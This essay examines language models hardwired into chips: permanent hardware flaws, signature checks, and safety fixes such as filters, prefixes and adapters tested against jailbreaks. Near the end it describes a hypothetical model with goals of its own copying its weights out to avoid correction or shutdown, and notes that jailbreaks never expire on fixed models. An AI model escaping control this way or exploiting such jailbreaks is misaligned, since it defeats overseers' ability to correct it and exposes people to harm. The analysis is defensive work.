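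The affected phones include the iPhone XS, XR and 11, which Trail of Bits had listed in 2019 as free of checkm8. An owner who replaced an iPhone X with an iPhone 11 to avoid checkm8 got a phone with a different permanent flaw that nobody had yet published. Replacing a hardwired model would carry a similar risk, because the new chip's weights would also be permanent and their faults might also take years to appear.

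In April 2018, security researcher Kate Temkin published a flaw in the boot ROM of Nvidia's Tegra X1, the processor in Nintendo's Switch games console. Nintendo had sold almost 18 million consoles by then. Here too, an attacker needed the device and a cable. The chip had a few patch slots, but only the factory could fill them, so Nintendo could fix the flaw in new consoles but not in those already built.

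The Switch also shows the limits of relying on physical access as a protection. For a phone, the need for a cable keeps strangers away from the owner's data. But the people most interested in the Switch's flaw were its owners, who already had the console and wanted to run their own software or pirated games. The buyer of a hardwired model might likewise want to get past its safeguards.

CVE-2019-0090 was a flaw in Intel's management engine, a small computer inside its chipsets that starts before the main processor and guards some of the machine's encryption keys. Intel issued firmware updates in May 2019. In March 2020 the security company Positive Technologies reported that the flaw was in ROM and affected nearly all Intel chipsets of the previous five years. The updates blocked a known way of exploiting it, but Positive Technologies expected there were others. Intel said an attacker would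 normally need physical access and advised owners to keep physical possession of their machines. Windows 11, released in 2021, accepts Intel processors from late 2017 onwards, so some affected computers were new enough to run it.

The damage in the two Apple cases would have been greater if Apple had relied on the boot ROM alone. Apple protected passcodes and keys with a separate component, the Secure Enclave. According to Trail of Bits, Apple designed the Enclave on the assumption that someone would find another boot ROM flaw. A product with a hardwired model could similarly be designed to stay tolerably safe when the model misbehaves, for example by giving the model no power to unlock a door or make a payment.

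### How engineers prepare for flaws they cannot rewrite

Engineers keep the fixed code as short as they can. A boot ROM that only finds, checks and starts the next program has fewer places for mistakes than one that also handles USB connections. The flaws in the Apple and Nvidia chips were in the USB code. This approach is of little use to the maker of a hardwired model, because the model itself is the fixed part. The Pentium's faulty table had 2,048 entries, while the HC1 holds eight billion weights, about four million times as many.

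They can also reserve patch slots. A slot holds the address of one instruction in the ROM and a pointer to replacement code in rewritable memory. Whenever the processor reaches that address, it runs the replacement instead of the faulty instruction and then returns to the ROM. Chips have few slots, and they help only with code that runs after the device has loaded them. Flawed code in the first few startup steps may run before then, which is one reason Nvidia's slots had to be filled at the factory.

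Attackers can also exploit anything rewritable, so the device should accept a patch only if it has the maker's digital signature. The device should also keep two copies of its firmware, running one while it writes an update to the other and switching over at the next start. If the new version fails to start properly, the device goes back to the old one. Google introduced this two-copy arrangement in Android in 2016, and it matters most for products that technicians cannot easily reach.

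A signature alone does not stop an attacker from installing an old version, because the maker signed that one too. Many devices therefore keep a counter that can only go up, often made of fuses, which are tiny links in the chip that can be burned but never restored. Each security update carries a number, and the device rejects any version numbered below its counter. The counter can therefore stop the device from going back to its second copy, which is kept for that purpose. Devices usually avoid this by raising the counter only after the new version has run successfully, so they accept both versions for a short period.

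All of these methods can protect the rewritable parts of a hardwired product, such as its adapters, filters and standing instructions. Preventing a return to an unsafe version is harder than in an ordinary device, because the factory model stays in the chip and runs whenever the adapter fails to load. A counter that rejects old adapters would not prevent this. The chip or its firmware would have to block all text output until it had loaded and checked a current adapter, and the maker would need to build in that rule before the first sale.

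### How a fixed signature check ages

The code that checks signatures is normally in the boot ROM, along with the maker's public key or a fingerprint of it. This makes the check hard to tamper with, but it also means the maker has to choose a signature method that will stay secure for the life of the device.

RSA, one of the most common methods, depends on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its two prime factors. Take the primes 3 and 11, whose product is 33. The device stores 33 and a public exponent, 3. The maker keeps a private exponent, 7, which anyone who knows the two primes can calculate. To sign the number 4, the maker raises it to the seventh power, giving 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The device raises 16 to the third power, giving 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the number signed. In practice, the signed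 number is a fingerprint of the whole update, and the product is hundreds of digits long. Anyone who factored it could sign updates as the maker, and every device with that key in its ROM would accept them.

Factoring 1,024-bit RSA keys, which have about 309 digits, is becoming easier. Standards bodies had already told organisations to stop using keys of this length, but old devices still contain them. In 2020, the largest RSA challenge number anyone had factored had 829 bits. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher factored an 896-bit one in September 2026 with the help of Claude and idle GPUs, the second record in just over two weeks.

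Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that in November Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found a cheaper way to factor 1,024-bit RSA keys and cut the cost of forging signatures with them. RSA keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

A longer key helps but does not protect against every advance. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) describes a forgery technique that is practical against 1,024-bit keys and lowers the estimated security of 2,048-bit and 4,096-bit keys in some uses.

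On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that internet security depends on. The flaws are mathematical, so correcting a program's code would not remove them. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and say the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. These newer methods use different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to them by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

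Companies can move servers to a new signature method, but a device whose signature check is in ROM can't switch unless its designers allowed for it. The maker of a hardwired model could therefore lose control of the adapters and filters, the only parts it can still correct. If someone learned to forge the maker's signature, the maker could either leave updates on, which would also let forged ones through, or turn them off and permanently keep the existing adapters and filters.

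Newer cryptographic methods may also become less secure over time. Anthropic reports that one of its researchers, working with Claude Mythos Preview, found an attack that halves the effective key size of HAWK, a candidate for a future NIST signature standard. For a scheme that was supposed to take 2¹²⁸ steps to break, such a loss would leave 2⁶⁴, the square root of the original number. The standards NIST has already adopted look stronger. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) covers four Anthropic papers on them. One presents new quantum attacks, but they would still need far more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three support the standards' security.

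A designer who has to build a permanent signature check today can reduce the risk by requiring two signatures based on different mathematics, so that a forger would have to break both. One could be a hash-based signature, which relies only on the strength of the function that makes the fingerprint. The US National Security Agency has recommended this type for firmware since 2022. The keys the agency recommends can sign only a limited number of updates, but firmware rarely needs more. The designer can also store several public keys, each with a fuse that retires it. Both measures lengthen the fixed code, which engineers try to keep short, but they seem worth it for a product meant to last fifteen years.

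### Whether to publish a flaw that nobody can fix

Researchers who find a security flaw usually tell the maker first and publish after an agreed period, often 90 days, so that users can install a fix before attackers learn the details. If no fix is possible, the delay protects only devices not yet built, and existing devices are just as vulnerable when it ends.

Keeping a flaw secret also does harm. People kept buying faulty Pentiums for months after Intel knew about the error, and the secrecy made the eventual outcry worse. By contrast, once checkm8 was made public in September 2019, a buyer could choose an iPhone 11 over an iPhone 8, and someone with sensitive data could stop leaving an old phone in hotel rooms.

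Keeping a flaw secret also works only until someone else finds it. Nicely found the Pentium error within months of Intel. At least two groups independently found the Tegra X1 flaw, and Anthropic and OpenAI each found cryptographic weaknesses on their own. In their joint statement, the companies cite cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

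Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI have published only that the weaknesses exist. They told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and are withholding their methods and the names of the algorithms. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) objects that this knowledge is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. It adds that the result is confusing, since three federal bodies said on 2 December that there was no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency, one of the three, called the discoveries "a significant threat" in its own notice the same day. Owners of old equipment can't tell from any of this whether its signature check is affected.

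Secrecy is easier to justify here than for a boot ROM flaw, because a replacement exists and every month of delay lets more systems move to it. With a ROM flaw, delay helps only as owners retire their devices. For such flaws, it seems best to publish which products are affected, what an attacker needs and what owners can do, but to withhold the working method for as long as possible. The CERT note on checkm8 covers the first three points in a few paragraphs, although the method was already public by then.

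A jailbreak for a hardwired model may be just a piece of text, which anyone can copy from a forum and type in without a cable or technical skill. Publishing it could therefore do more harm than publishing a boot ROM exploit. It would also be harder to keep secret, because ordinary users might stumble on it. Researchers could still name the affected chips and describe the kind of request that gets past the model's safeguards without publishing the exact wording.

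### How far the comparison with AI models holds

The Pentium fault had an exact location and a correct value. Once engineers knew that five entries should hold 2, they could explain every wrong answer and prove that the new table was right. They could also predict which divisions were at risk, because a dangerous divisor has six consecutive ones at a particular place in its binary form. Cleve Moler, a founder of the software company MathWorks, worked with several others on a way to use this in software. The program looked for risky divisors and, when it found one, multiplied both numbers by 15/16 before dividing. This leaves the answer unchanged, since

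(15/16 × a) ÷ (15/16 × b) = a ÷ b,

but it moves the divisor away from the bad entries. Owners who used such software got correct answers from a faulty chip.

Usually nobody can identify which weights make a model flatter its users or give instructions for building a weapon. Training adjusts huge numbers of weights together, and no equation gives the correct value for any one of them. Five wrong entries out of 2,048 were enough to cause a fault in the Pentium, whereas the model in the HC1 still works although Taalas rounded its weights. A model tolerates small errors in individual weights because its behaviour depends on many of them at once, and for the same reason a handful of patch slots would be unlikely to correct it. When OpenAI found that GPT-4o had become sycophantic, it restored the whole previous model rather than trying to edit the faulty one.

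Unsafe requests also have no marker as clear as the six consecutive 1s in dangerous divisors. People can ask for the same thing in endless ways, and harmless requests can look much like harmful ones, so a filter can only estimate which requests are dangerous. When it flags one, it often has to refuse it, whereas Moler's program could detect every dangerous divisor and still give the right answer.

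A model is in one respect easier to work around than a boot ROM, because it only turns text into more text, and other software handles that text before and after unless the whole system is sealed into one chip. A boot ROM runs before any other code, so nothing on the device can check what it does. A model's maker can put corrections in the surrounding software without knowing which weights are at fault, or add an adapter that shifts the model's output as a whole. Neither kind of correction targets a known set of bad entries, so the maker can judge it only by testing how the model then behaves.

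## Can a safety fix be added around fixed weights?

A language model turns text into tokens, passes lists of numbers through its layers, scores every possible next token and picks one. A maker that can't change the weights can still intervene at any of these steps if the product has a rewritable component there. Standing instructions and filters stay outside the model and require little from the chip. Fixes that act between the layers need circuits and memory that the designer must include before manufacture.

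Researchers have tested most of these fixes, but the safety experiments below all used ordinary computers, so they are evidence about hardwired chips only by analogy. Two are fairly close to the hardwired case. One repaired Llama 3.1 8B, the model in Taalas's HC1 chip, and the other repaired models with 4-bit weights.

### System instructions

The simplest fix is to add a sentence to the system prompt, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. This needs no hardware beyond some memory for the text. But the sentence is only one part of the model's input, so a user's text can override it.

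*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) tested a one-line safety instruction on three small models that further training had made too compliant. Without the instruction, each model gave unsafe answers to 68 to 70 percent of 320 harmful requests. With it, the share fell to 28 percent for Llama 3 8B, 40 percent for Gemma 2 9B and 57 percent for Mistral 7B. Every jailbreak attempt succeeded with or without the instruction.

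A longer and better-written prompt might do more, but on a hardwired chip it uses scarce memory. For every token in the context, each layer of the model stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values. Chong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CHIPSMORE*, give a formula for the size of this record. For one conversation it is

bytes = tokens × layers × 2 × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number.

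Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers. At 16 bits (two bytes) per number, storing one token's keys and values takes 32 × 2 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, so a 500-token system prompt takes about 66 MB. A data-centre GPU has tens of gigabytes of memory for this, whereas the HC1 keeps its context in SRAM on the chip.

### Input and output filters

A filter, like the one Anthropic added to Claude Fable 5, reads the conversation and can stop it. The filter can run on separate hardware, which the maker can update.

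The best-tested filters also come from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a pair of them, one that checks the user's request and one that checks the answer as the model writes it. The developers trained both on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. When a new danger appears, they can extend the list and retrain the filters.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers could exploit this arrangement by making the request and the answer each look harmless when read separately. The new version reads the answer together with the request. A first check that uses little compute covers every conversation and passes suspicious ones, about 5.5 percent of the traffic, to a larger filter built from Claude Haiku 4.5.

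Outside testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the new system, in about 198,000 attempts. They were looking for one technique that would get detailed answers to all eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody found one, but one tester found a technique that worked on more than five. At the older system's failure rate, the same number of attempts would have produced about four such techniques, so finding only one suggests an improvement, but the numbers are too small to prove it. This is still the most demanding test of any fix described here, because the testers could change their approach whenever the filter stopped them. In a similar contest over an intermediate version, nobody found a technique that got detailed answers to every question either, but experts working outside the contest found some with automated tools and considerable effort.

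The filter had little effect on ordinary users. During a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it flagged 0.05 percent of requests. The 2025 filters had refused 0.38 percent.

These results cover weapons, where a filter can look for fairly specific content. Flattery and careless medical advice are less clearly defined, and a filter could only block bad answers, not supply better ones. If OpenAI had blocked every sycophantic reply from GPT-4o, many users would have received no reply.

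Speed is another problem if the device has to run its own filter. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a filter with four billion weights does about 8 billion operations per token. The HC1 writes about 17,000 tokens a second, so a filter that kept up would need 136 trillion operations a second, enough to require a second accelerator. Screening first with a check that takes little compute lowers the average to about 7.5 trillion. But the average matters less on a device with a single user, because the larger filter has to read the whole of any suspicious conversation. The device would then have to slow down or show unchecked text. A maker could avoid this by hardwiring the filter too, but then nobody could correct it.

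### Constraints on token selection

The model gives each token in its vocabulary a score. Software turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token, and the maker can change the rule it uses to pick. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the software bans the first token, it divides the other two probabilities by their sum, and they become 0.6 and 0.4.

Banning words does little for safety, since a model can express the same idea in other words. Allowing only certain outputs is much more effective. If a hardwired model controls a heating system, the surrounding software can restrict it to a list of twenty commands. The model might still choose the wrong command, but it can't issue any other, whatever a user types. This may be the most dependable fix for a narrow product, but it doesn't work for a chatbot, which has to be able to write almost anything.

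The maker also needs access to the scores. In Li's design, the host computer picks the token, so an ordinary software update could add a new rule. The HNLPU's rule is fixed, and Bajic lists only the context length and the adapters as adjustable on the HC1.

### Learned prefixes

Each token enters the model as a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. A learned prefix is a series of such lists that software places before the user's text, without changing the weights. Training can set these lists to any values, while a written instruction can use only the lists that belong to real tokens, so a learned prefix can steer the model in ways that no wording could.

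Arif and colleagues propose such prefixes as safety patches that a vendor could send out between major releases. Their prefix has 50 lists of numbers. For Llama 2 7B, that is about 200,000 numbers, or 0.003 percent of the model's size. They first train the prefix until the faulty model imitates the answers of a safer one. They then take pairs of answers to the same prompt, one from each model, and adjust the prefix to make the safer answer more likely. The safer model can come from another developer, because the method uses only its text. Training the prefix for Llama 2 7B used 1,079 examples and took under two hours.

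On the three compliant models, which had 4-bit weights, the prefix cut unsafe answers from about 70 percent to zero. It also cut the success rate of three kinds of jailbreak from 100 percent to zero. One of these adapted to the defence by using a second model to rewrite the request after each refusal, but it had only five tries. Arif and colleagues leave open whether the prefix would withstand stronger adaptive attacks.

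The zeros are hard to trust. A model that refuses everything would also score zero, and the paper reports no test of how often the patched models refused harmless requests. It does report perplexity, a measure of how predictable the text is, and for all three models the patched version and the safer model match to four decimal places. Identical stock refusals would explain the match, but the sample refusals in the paper differ slightly.

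The results on toxic language are weaker but more believable. The researchers gave each model prompts that tend to draw abuse, sampled 25 continuations of each, and counted the prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation. For Llama 3 8B, the fix reduced the share of such prompts from 98 to 46 percent, while a written instruction reduced it to 89 percent. For Llama 2 7B, the fix reduced it from 99 to 12.5 percent. Both models kept nearly all of their score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A third model, Aya 23, produced almost no toxic output with the fix but lost more than five points on MMLU.

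Prefixes did badly when one model needed several repairs. A prefix trained only against toxic language lowered Llama 2 7B's toxic rate to 43 percent. When the researchers trained the prefix further against gender bias, the rate rose to 58 percent, even though they mixed in examples from the first repair. After a third round, on refusing harmful requests, it was 85 percent. Using a separate prefix for each fault together gave a rate of 93 percent. Averaging the prefixes was worse still, and the model refused only 8 percent of harmful requests, fewer than with no patch. The patches therefore do not seem to be composable, although Arif and colleagues describe them that way. This matters more for a chip than for a model whose next version will include all the repairs, since a hardwired model might accumulate ten years of them.

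A chip can use a learned prefix only if it accepts lists of numbers that match no token. The HNLPU stores each token's list in rewritable memory, so an operator could in principle overwrite the lists for 50 rarely used tokens with the prefix. Like any other text, the prefix also takes up context memory, about 6.6 MB for 50 tokens in Llama 3.1 8B.

### Adjustments to internal activations

The numbers that pass from one layer to the next are called activations. Researchers have found that some behaviours correspond to a direction in these numbers. For refusal, earlier studies that Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, draw on found that one direction, or a few, largely determine whether a model refuses. A maker can therefore make refusal more likely by adding a fixed list v to the activations h at some layer:

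new h = h + s × v,

where s sets the strength. For Llama 3.1 8B, v takes up only 8 kilobytes. But this adds the same push to every conversation, so a value of s that stops most harmful answers may also make the model refuse recipes and homework. Arif and colleagues warn of such side effects in their comparison of methods, and add that several adjustments at once may conflict.

In published tests, reading activations has worked better than changing them. The first check in Anthropic's new filter is a probe, which multiplies the activations by a list of learned weights and adds up the results. A high total means the conversation looks harmful. A probe on all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B would need about 131,000 weights and 262,000 operations per token, about 1/30,000 of what the four-billion-weight filter needs. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, Cunningham and colleagues' probe almost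 matched the filter based on Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Using both worked better than using either alone.

A probe could therefore give a hardwired chip a filter that keeps up with it, but only if the chip makes its activations available. In Li's design, the activations pass through the host computer at every layer because the host computes attention, so software there could read or change them. A chip that keeps all the layers inside needs a built-in way to access them, and Bajic's announcement of the HC1 doesn't mention one.

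### LoRA adapters

An adapter also works inside the model, but its push depends on the input. With W fixed and A and B in rewritable memory, the chip computes y = Wx + BAx. This is easiest to follow at rank 1, where A is a single row, a, and B a single column, b. The formula then becomes

y = Wx + (a · x) b.

The product a · x is a single number that measures how strongly the input matches the pattern in a. Suppose training has found an a that gives 5 for a harmful request and 0.1 for a recipe. The adapter then adds 5b to the table's output for the harmful request, which can be enough to make the model refuse, but only 0.1b for the recipe. An adapter of rank 16 has sixteen such pairs of a and b in every table it covers.

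Refusal seems to need very few added weights. Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained three step-by-step reasoning models, with 7 to 14 billion weights each, to refuse harmful requests. Rank-1 adapters made the models about as safe as retraining all the weights did, and preserved much more of their ability in mathematics, science and programming. Adapting 16 layers in the middle of the model was often enough. The study used plain harmful questions and left out jailbreaks, which the researchers think filters and similar defences should handle.

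Their theory also indicates where adapters will fail. An adapter can learn a change well only if the change has no more independent parts than roughly the adapter's rank. Refusing is one simple behaviour applied to many requests, but correcting thousands of unrelated factual errors would take many separate changes, and a low-rank adapter is unlikely to make them all.

#### Whether an adapter fits on the chip

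Adapters commonly cover two of the tables in the attention part of each layer, the query and value tables. In Llama 3.1 8B the query table has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and the value table has 1,024 rows and 4,096 columns. At rank 16, each layer needs

16 × (4,096 + 4,096) + 16 × (1,024 + 4,096) = 212,992 weights.

Over 32 layers this comes to 6.8 million numbers, less than 0.1 percent of the model. At 16 bits each, they take up about 14 MB. The table compares this with other uses of the same memory, all for Llama 3.1 8B at the same precision.

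| What the rewritable memory holds | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Probe on all 32 layers | 0.3 MB |
| Rank-1 adapter on one feed-forward table per layer | 1.2 MB |
| Learned prefix, or written instruction, of 50 tokens | 6.6 MB |
| Rank-16 adapter on the query and value tables | 14 MB |
| System prompt of 500 tokens | 66 MB |
| Rank-16 adapter on all seven tables in each layer | 84 MB |
| Conversation of 2,048 tokens | 268 MB |

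A 14 MB adapter on two tables takes about as much memory as 100 tokens of conversation, much less than a long system prompt. Taalas has not published how much SRAM the HC1 has, but Bajic's speed figures come from tests with about 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. That context would take over 250 MB if stored at 16 bits, or half that at 8 bits. If all of it fits in the SRAM, the adapter should fit too.

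*ROMA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip that exists only as a design, with 1.86 GB of read-only memory for the base model and 288 MB of SRAM for adapters and context. The paper also calculates how much conversation would fit in less SRAM, using a Llama model with three billion weights. With 64 MB, a rank-16 adapter would leave room for 736 tokens, and a rank-64 adapter would leave room for none. With 256 MB, the rank-16 adapter would leave room for 3,808 tokens. A cheap chip with little SRAM could therefore nominally support adapters but have no room for one alongside a useful conversation.

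#### How well adapters repair a model

In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to a repair of the HC1. They trained adapters for the instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe answers, then tested the model on other jailbreak collections. The share of successful attacks fell from 18.3 to 0.45 percent on one of these, WildJailbreak, and from 24.6 to 0.24 percent on another, SaladBench. Scores for conversation, general knowledge, mathematics and programming each dropped by less than 2 percent.

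Retraining all the weights on the same examples stopped slightly more attacks, but the model's MMLU score fell from 54 to 9 and it often refused harmless requests. Adding ordinary examples to the training protected its knowledge, but 15 percent of the WildJailbreak attacks then succeeded. For this kind of flaw, a maker that can only add adapters might therefore do no worse than one that can retrain the whole model.

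Mou and colleagues explain the result by comparing the input directions that matter most to the original weight tables with those that matter most to the correction. With adapters, the two sets were almost at right angles, so the correction barely affected what the model already did. With full retraining, they overlapped much more.

The same method worked less well on Mistral 7B, lowering its MMLU score by about 6 percent and leaving 7 percent of the WildJailbreak attacks successful. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that adapters lost their advantage on a model trained to follow instructions rather than to reason, yet Mou and colleagues used them successfully on that type of model. The two studies measured different abilities, and their disagreement remains unresolved. Mou and colleagues also took their attacks from fixed collections. They acknowledge that no attacker studied the repaired model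 and looked for a new way in, as Anthropic's testers did.

Successive repairs worked better with adapters than with prefixes. Mou and colleagues split their training jailbreaks into three groups and added one group per round. The attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell from 18.3 percent to 10.8, then 5.75, then 1.5, with little loss elsewhere. But all three rounds addressed the same fault, whereas Arif and colleagues' repairs addressed different ones. Whether successive repairs build on each other or interfere may well depend on whether they address the same fault.

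Arif and colleagues also compared the two methods on toxic language. A rank-16 adapter on Llama 2 7B reduced toxicity by 73 percent and a prefix reduced it by 69 percent, but the adapter slowed the model by 24 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for the prefix. A chip with circuits for adapters might lose less speed. In ROMA, raising the rank from 16 to 64 added less than 5 percent to the time needed to read a prompt.

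#### Adapters on heavily compressed weights

The HC1's 3-bit and 6-bit weights differ from those in any of these safety tests. If compression has changed a table from W to W + E, an adapter trained on the original leaves an error behind, because the chip computes

(W + E)x + BAx.

The extra term Ex might weaken the repair or change the model in unrelated ways. The maker can avoid this by training the adapter on an exact software copy of the model in the chip. Anyone else training an adapter would need that copy too, so if the maker closes down without publishing it, owners with the skill to train a new adapter will have nothing accurate to train it on.

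Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *BitROM* that adapters can work on even coarser weights. They took models meant for read-only memory, whose weights are all +1, 0 or −1, and added adapters with 6-bit weights, amounting to 0.2 to 0.3 percent of the model. The adapters raised a seven-billion-weight model's score on a reading-comprehension test from 32.5 to 40.8. This is direct evidence that adapters can make the kind of model such chips would carry more useful, but nobody appears to have published a similar test of safety.

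### Does an adapter make the chip patchable?

Some designers already rely on adapters for repairs. *TOM* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a chip for phones and robots that stores its base model in read-only memory. New hardware would replace the base model perhaps once a year, and adapters in SRAM would correct its errors in the meantime. The experiments make this plausible for one important class of error, the failure to refuse, but they don't cover sycophancy, the fault in OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

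Even a good adapter helps only if it reaches the device, passes the signature check and loads again after every restart. It also has to share the chip with other adapters. Taalas told The Next Platform that the HC1's adapters are for customising the model, so a customer may already be using them for its own purposes. The chip can add two adapters together,

y = Wx + B₁A₁x + B₂A₂x,

which amounts to one adapter with the two ranks added, and takes up the memory of both. But the customer's adapter can undo the repair without anyone intending it. Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, point out that even a little unsafe material in an adapter's training data can seriously weaken a model's safety. Their method cleans up an adapter after training. It compares a model before and after safety training to find the directions that the training changed, and then shrinks the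 parts of the adapter that point elsewhere. In tests with deliberately harmful training data, this greatly reduced successful attacks and kept most of the adapter's usefulness. A maker could require such a step before it signs a customer's adapter. Another approach, in *Compliance2LoRA* (2026), is to have a second network generate an adapter for whichever set of safety rules applies, which might avoid piling one repair on another.

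In Chong and colleagues' design, the SRAM that holds adapters can hold context when there is no adapter. This uses memory efficiently, but it gives operators a reason to switch off a safety adapter, because doing so makes room for longer conversations.

The adapter also leaves the fault in the chip, so the fault can return whenever the adapter is missing. Arif and colleagues count easy removal as an advantage of their prefixes, and it does help a vendor that has sent out a bad patch. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues' warning about unsafe data implies that retraining an ordinary model may not delete a dangerous ability either. But the maker of an ordinary model can replace the old file with the retrained one on every machine it controls, whereas a hardwired chip keeps the uncorrected model for as long as it works.

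The risk that someone will remove the adapter depends on who controls the chip and what they want. A company that runs hardwired chips in its own servers can keep the adapter loaded, and users can't remove it. Parents have no reason to remove an adapter that stops a toy from talking about knives. An owner who wants help with a weapon does have a reason, and the maker can prevent the removal only if the chip won't run without the adapter and the owner can't get around that lock.

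## Are fixed weights harder or easier to attack?

An attacker may want to alter a hardwired model, steal it or jailbreak it into answering a harmful request. Fixed weights make a model harder to alter and usually harder to steal, but they also preserve every weakness that a jailbreak exploits. Nobody appears to have published an attack on a hardwired language model, so the evidence comes from one author's cost estimates for a simulated chip and, by analogy, from experiments on ordinary models.

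### Weights that nobody can alter

An intruder who takes over an ordinary computer can replace its model with a retrained copy, and the user may not notice. No software can do this to a hardwired chip, because nothing on the chip can write to the base weights. This protection starts only at manufacture, so a flaw that someone hid in the weights before then is permanent too.

Weights in ordinary memory can also change through faults. A stray particle can flip a bit, and attackers can flip bits deliberately in some kinds of memory, an effect called Rowhammer. One bit can matter a great deal. The common 16-bit format stores a positive weight as

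2^(e − 15) × (1 + f),

where e is a five-bit exponent and f is a fraction. A weight of 0.5 has f = 0 and e = 14, which is 01110 in binary. If the first bit of the exponent flips, e becomes 30 and the weight becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768. Mask ROM doesn't store its bits as electric charge, so they can't flip in this way. A disturbance in the power supply could still spoil a calculation, but the chip would use the correct weights again for the next token. Adapters and context sit in SRAM, where stray bit flips remain possible.

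### What it would cost to copy them

A thief with access to the machine can steal an ordinary model by copying a file. Li estimates that this takes less than an hour, and the paper's cost estimates vary from nothing to $2,000. To copy the weights from a hardwired chip, the thief would have to take it apart and reconstruct its circuits, which Li expects to cost more than $50,000.

Li's other figures suggest that physical copying would cost well over the $50,000 minimum. Renting the equipment costs $5,000 to $10,000 a day, so $50,000 would cover five to ten days, but Li expects the work to take three to six months. Buying the equipment costs $500,000 to $2 million.

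Li also acknowledges that a side-channel attack might be cheaper. This kind of attack infers a chip's secrets from signals such as its power use, without opening the chip. Fixed weights make it easier, because the chip repeats the same operations with the same numbers and an attacker can collect measurements for as long as necessary. Li estimates that the equipment costs about $70,000, though a hardware security laboratory may already own it. Such attacks normally recover cryptographic keys of 128 or 256 bits, but Li notes that recovering billions of weights would require new techniques. Defences would add 10 to 20 percent to the chip's area and power use.

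Li's analysis leaves out a weakness in the design itself. The host computer sees some of the numbers that enter and leave the fixed tables, and because multiplying by a table is a simple operation, software on the host might be able to deduce some of the weights from those numbers. A chip that contains all the model's layers exposes much less.

It is unclear how these figures apply to Taalas's HC1. Li assumes a chip with 28-nanometre features, while the HC1 uses a 6-nanometre process, according to CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026). Smaller features are harder to read. But only two of the HC1's layers differ between models, so once someone had worked out the rest, a thief would have fewer layers to study.

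Li considers an extraction cost of $50,000 a practical deterrent for models that cost $500,000 to $5 million to train, and recommends further protection for those that cost more than $50 million. For a $50 million model, the thief would pay a thousandth of the training cost, and would pay it only once. *AI baked into silicon* says it is an advantage that nobody can copy a chip like a file, but a model loses this advantage once one person extracts its weights and posts them online.

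Many thieves would not need the exact weights, because they could train a substitute on the model's answers, a method called distillation. The provider of a hosted model can notice a customer who collects answers on a large scale and close the account. The owner of an HC1 could collect about 1.5 billion tokens a day at the chip's advertised speed without anyone being able to notice.

A thief could also steal the model before it reaches the chip, either from the developer, which has the weights as files, or from the foundry, which has the patterns that encode them. *LLA* (2025) proposes protecting models in the supply chain by scrambling part of a model so that it works properly only on hardware with the right key. A hardwired chip might use a similar lock, with the key added after manufacture so that the foundry never has a working model. But *LLA* acknowledges that someone with enough computing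 power could use distillation to replace the locked part.

### Could a hardwired model copy itself?

Some people worry that an advanced AI model could steal its own weights, which safety researchers call self-exfiltration. A model that works as an agent can run programs and use networks. If it had goals of its own, it might copy its weights to a computer outside its developer's control, where nobody could correct it or switch it off.

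One argument is that hardwiring would reduce this risk to nearly zero, because if every deployed model ran only on chips with its weights built in, the machine would contain no file of weights to send. Critics reply that this blocks only one route, and that it is a mistake in security thinking to conclude from this that the total risk is near zero. Defenders also have to consider routes that nobody has thought of yet, so being unable to name another one proves little.

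The critics have the better case, because the weights of a hardwired model almost always exist somewhere else. Training changes the weights, so it has to happen on ordinary computers with rewritable memory. The developer also needs an exact software copy of the finished model to test it and to train adapters for it. A model could escape during training or testing, before anyone ordered a chip. After deployment, a model that could break into other machines could search the developer's or the foundry's files for the weights.

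The argument fails for the HC1 simply because its model is already public. A program running on an HC1 server could download the original Llama and run it elsewhere.

Hardwired chips could make a secret model's weights harder to steal. A company that serves the model from thousands of ordinary servers has thousands of places from which the weights could leak. If it used hardwired chips instead, it could keep the only weight files on a few machines with no network connection. That would protect against both human thieves and a model trying to copy itself out. It would not stop a model from causing harm where it already runs, for example by misusing the accounts and tools its users have given it.

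### Jailbreaks that never expire

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) observes that any particular jailbreak becomes less effective as vendors update their models and filters, although the underlying weakness remains. If nobody can update the model, there is no reason for a jailbreak to become less effective, and it will work on every chip with the same weights.

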